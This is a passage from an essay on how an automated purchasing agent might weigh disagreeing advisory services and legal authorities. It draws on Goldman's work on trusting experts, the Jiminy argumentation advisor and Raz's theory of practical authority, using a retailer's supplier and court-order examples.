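All these calculations use known error rates, but the agent will often have to choose between services that nobody has tested. The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined the human version of this problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably trust one of two disagreeing experts without being able to judge the subject itself, and discusses five kinds of evidence:

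- The experts' arguments. A novice can't check the technical claims, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections standing.
- Agreement from other experts.
- Assessments by people who can judge experts, including degrees and professional licences.
- The experts' interests and biases.
- Their track records.

Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply may show only that someone is a practised debater. An agent should ignore smoothness, since language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong.

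*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes between assessing the issue oneself and assessing the reliability of the people who disagree about it. It calls the first "extremely unpromising" for novices, because the experts' training gives them such an advantage. An agent that can read statutes isn't a complete novice, so it may do better than a human novice would. But if it runs on the same model as one of its advisors, its own reading of the statute may just repeat that advisor's mistake.

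### When agreement counts

An expert who copies another adds no evidence, and Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that this can hold even when the copying is partial. If a second expert repeats 80% of the first one's true opinions and 80% of the false ones, the 80% appears in both the numerator and denominator of the likelihood ratio and cancels out. Agreement adds weight only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

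The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, people may treat experts' opinions as independent and count them. Goldman disagreed because people in the same field often learn from the same sources. The results for language models support Goldman's caution.

A retailer can test whether two services' errors are independent by looking at the forbidden orders that one commercial service approved. If the other service also approves about 60% of them, the errors look independent. If it approves 95% of them, its agreement adds almost no evidence.

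### Track records without an answer key

Goldman considers track records perhaps the novice's best evidence. A novice who doesn't know the answers can't mark an expert's work at first, but can mark some of it later, when the answers become easy to check. Today only a specialist can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and check. Similarly, the retailer can save each service's answers about judgments under appeal and mark them when the appeal courts rule. An agent that learns from experience how much weight to give each service needs such results.

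Even before any results arrive, the retailer can learn something from how often its services agree, provided that they err independently and are equally accurate about allowed and forbidden orders. Two services that are right with probabilities a and b agree on a share of orders equal to

a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Three services form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknowns. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of orders, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If each service does better than guessing, A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 70%.

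This method fails if one advisor copies another. Suppose A is right 90% of the time and B 80%, but C secretly copies B. The same equations then imply that B and C are always right and that A is right only 74% of the time. The retailer would dismiss its best advisor for disagreeing with the other two. It therefore needs at least some orders for which it knows the right answer.

### Advice against the advisor's own interest

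A source's interests are often easier to discover than its accuracy. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The difference doesn't measure bias exactly, because companies may prefer to fund studies of drugs that already look promising. Still, a favourable report from a company is weaker evidence if companies almost always publish favourable reports.

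An unfavourable report from the same company should count for more. Suppose the commercial services earn a commission on approved orders, which leads them to approve 60% of forbidden ones. They refuse the other 40%, but only 10% of allowed orders, because they lose money by refusing and seldom do it without a good reason. A "forbidden" from one of them multiplies the odds that the order is forbidden by 4, while a "permitted" multiplies the odds that it is allowed by only 1.5.

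The agent has to know the advisor's interests. A service that also works for a rival supplier may gain from advising against a purchase, and one that fears lawsuits may advise against anything doubtful.

### Jiminy: comparing reasons instead of advisors

An agent can also compare the reasons its advisors give. Jiminy, named after the cricket who advises Pinocchio, is a design for a moral advisor that settles conflicts between stakeholders by formal argument. The design appeared in *The Jiminy Advisor* (2018), and *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) summarises how it works. Real stakeholders couldn't reply quickly enough, so a software representative argues for each of them from a symbolic model of that stakeholder's norms. Jiminy then works through these steps:

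1. It compares the stakeholders' arguments, which may already settle the conflict.
2. If they don't, it combines the stakeholders' norms, in case they contain a solution together that none of them contains alone.
3. If that fails too, it uses rules that depend on the context to decide which stakeholder takes precedence.

The comparison uses abstract argumentation, which depends only on which arguments attack which, not on how persuasive they sound. In a common version, an argument stands if nothing attacks it or if all its attackers have fallen, and it falls if an argument that stands attacks it.

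For tonight's order, the supplier's representative might argue that the contract requires the retailer to buy. The tax authority's representative objects, citing the judgment, and the retailer's representative replies that the appeal court has suspended it. If nobody answers that reply, it defeats the tax authority's objection and the agent places the order. But if the tax authority's representative adds that the suspension only delays payment and leaves the finding in force, the agent does not place the order.

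If neither side's argument defeated the other's, combining the norms might help. Perhaps the tax authority mainly wants to prevent the supplier from keeping any more VAT, and the contract doesn't specify who receives the VAT. The retailer could then place the order and pay the VAT directly to the tax authority, if the law allows it.

This approach copes well with copied opinions, because one good rebuttal defeats a bad argument even if ten services repeat it. In a majority vote, those ten services would win. The record of arguments may also make the decision easier to explain to a person. But an argument built on a false fact stands until somebody attacks it, so one poisoned advisor can win with a lie that the others fail to notice. Somebody also has to write the precedence rules, which decide the hardest cases.

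### Raz's objection to weighing

Some philosophers would object that a legal authority's decision isn't evidence to be weighed at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authorities, such as a doctor whose diagnosis gives a patient a reason to believe something, from practical authorities, whose directives give people reasons to act. Tonight's calculation treated the state service as a theoretical authority. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz set out an influential account of practical authority that rests on three claims:

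- Under the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.
- Under the normal justification thesis, an authority normally becomes legitimate because people follow those reasons better by obeying it than by deciding for themselves.
- Under the pre-emption thesis, a legitimate directive replaces the reasons it settles, so people shouldn't weigh it against them.

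Suppose a court orders the retailer to pay a supplier's old invoices within 14 days, but two very accurate commercial services conclude that the retailer never owed the money. On Raz's view, their conclusions don't override the order, because the court's job was to settle that question. The judge has already considered the retailer's arguments, so an agent that weighed those arguments against the order would be counting them twice.

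Pre-emption has limits. A manager's instruction may replace an employee's own view of which task is more efficient, but not the employee's concern that a task is dangerous. Raz also doubted that states have as much authority as they claim, because his test has to be met separately for each person and each subject.

### The critics' replies

Critics answer that it can't be rational to ignore the facts of a case. If obeying an order would obviously do harm, a sensible person makes an exception, but looking for exceptions seems to bring back the weighing that the order was meant to replace. Raz replied that people should make exceptions in clear cases without searching for less obvious ones. They could disregard an order that names the wrong company, for example, but not one based on a debatable reading of a contract.

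Others accept that legal orders matter but deny that they replace other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) describes several versions of this view. Stephen Perry argues that an order changes how much the other reasons weigh. David Enoch thinks it changes the circumstances and so triggers reasons people already had. Frederick Schauer and Massimo Renzo hold that it creates only a presumption, which strong enough evidence can rebut. Gur argues that a legal requirement can itself be a reason to comply, as long as it rests on values the law is suited to serve.

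Himma (2024) argues in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* that the idea of replacing reasons is unnecessary. In one of Raz's examples, Ann has until midnight to accept a complicated investment offer. She is too tired to trust her judgement, so she turns the offer down without weighing its merits. Raz used the case to illustrate a reason for not acting on the merits. Himma replies that ordinary weighing explains it just as well. For instance, the risk of making an expensive mistake while tired is itself a reason to say no.

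That may be right about Ann, but the difference matters for an agent that can collect opinions almost without limit. Suppose it treats a court order as evidence of 10,000 to 1 that the retailer must pay. If each contrary answer from a commercial service multiplies the odds that the retailer doesn't have to pay by 1.5, then 23 independent answers outweigh the order, and the agent could collect them in a minute.

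A defender of weighing would say that this agent has misunderstood the question. The services' answers bear on whether the retailer owed the money before the case, whereas the order requires the retailer to pay now. This is a good reply, but in practice it leads to the same instruction as Raz's view, that the agent must not count those answers against the order. If the retailer thinks the court was wrong, it can appeal.

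### What to weigh and whom to obey

The agent still has to know that the order is genuine. Raz's account requires people to be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, and Placani criticises the account on this ground in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The agent can look up a court order by its case number in the court's own register and confirm that it is in force and names the retailer. It shouldn't test the order by asking whether the decision seems correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if people could recognise an authoritative statement only by judging its content, nothing would distinguish it from advice.

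The philosopher Stephen Darwall described a financial adviser whose clients would make more money by following every instruction, but who has no right to demand that they do. Darwall meant this as an objection to Raz's test, but it also fits a commercial lookup service that is accurate yet has no authority.

The purchasing agent can sort its questions accordingly:

| Question | What the agent should do |
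|---|---|
| Has the supplier paid since the judgment? | Weigh the evidence, giving most weight to official payment records |
| How will the appeal court probably rule? | Weigh the advisors' predictions |
| Does a judgment under appeal count as "final and binding"? | Follow a binding ruling if there is one, and otherwise weigh predictions of how a court would rule |
| Is this court order genuine and in force? | Check the court's register |
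| Must the retailer obey an order it thinks is wrong? | Obey it unless a court suspends or reverses it, and tell the retailer's lawyers |
| Which country's authority decides? | Find out who has jurisdiction, and escalate if the answer is unclear |

The agent should weigh tonight's advisory from the state service against the commercial approvals because the service only reports what the rules are. The claim that it is right nine times in ten makes sense only if someone else, such as a court, determines the right answer. If the tax authority itself had issued a valid notice forbidding the retailer to buy from this supplier, the commercial approvals would be irrelevant.

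When two real authorities give opposite orders, the agent can't decide which to obey by weighing how accurate each one is. If an Irish court orders the retailer to pay the supplier and a Polish court freezes the same money, the agent should leave the money where it is and alert the retailer's lawyers immediately, so that they can go back to the courts before the payment is due.
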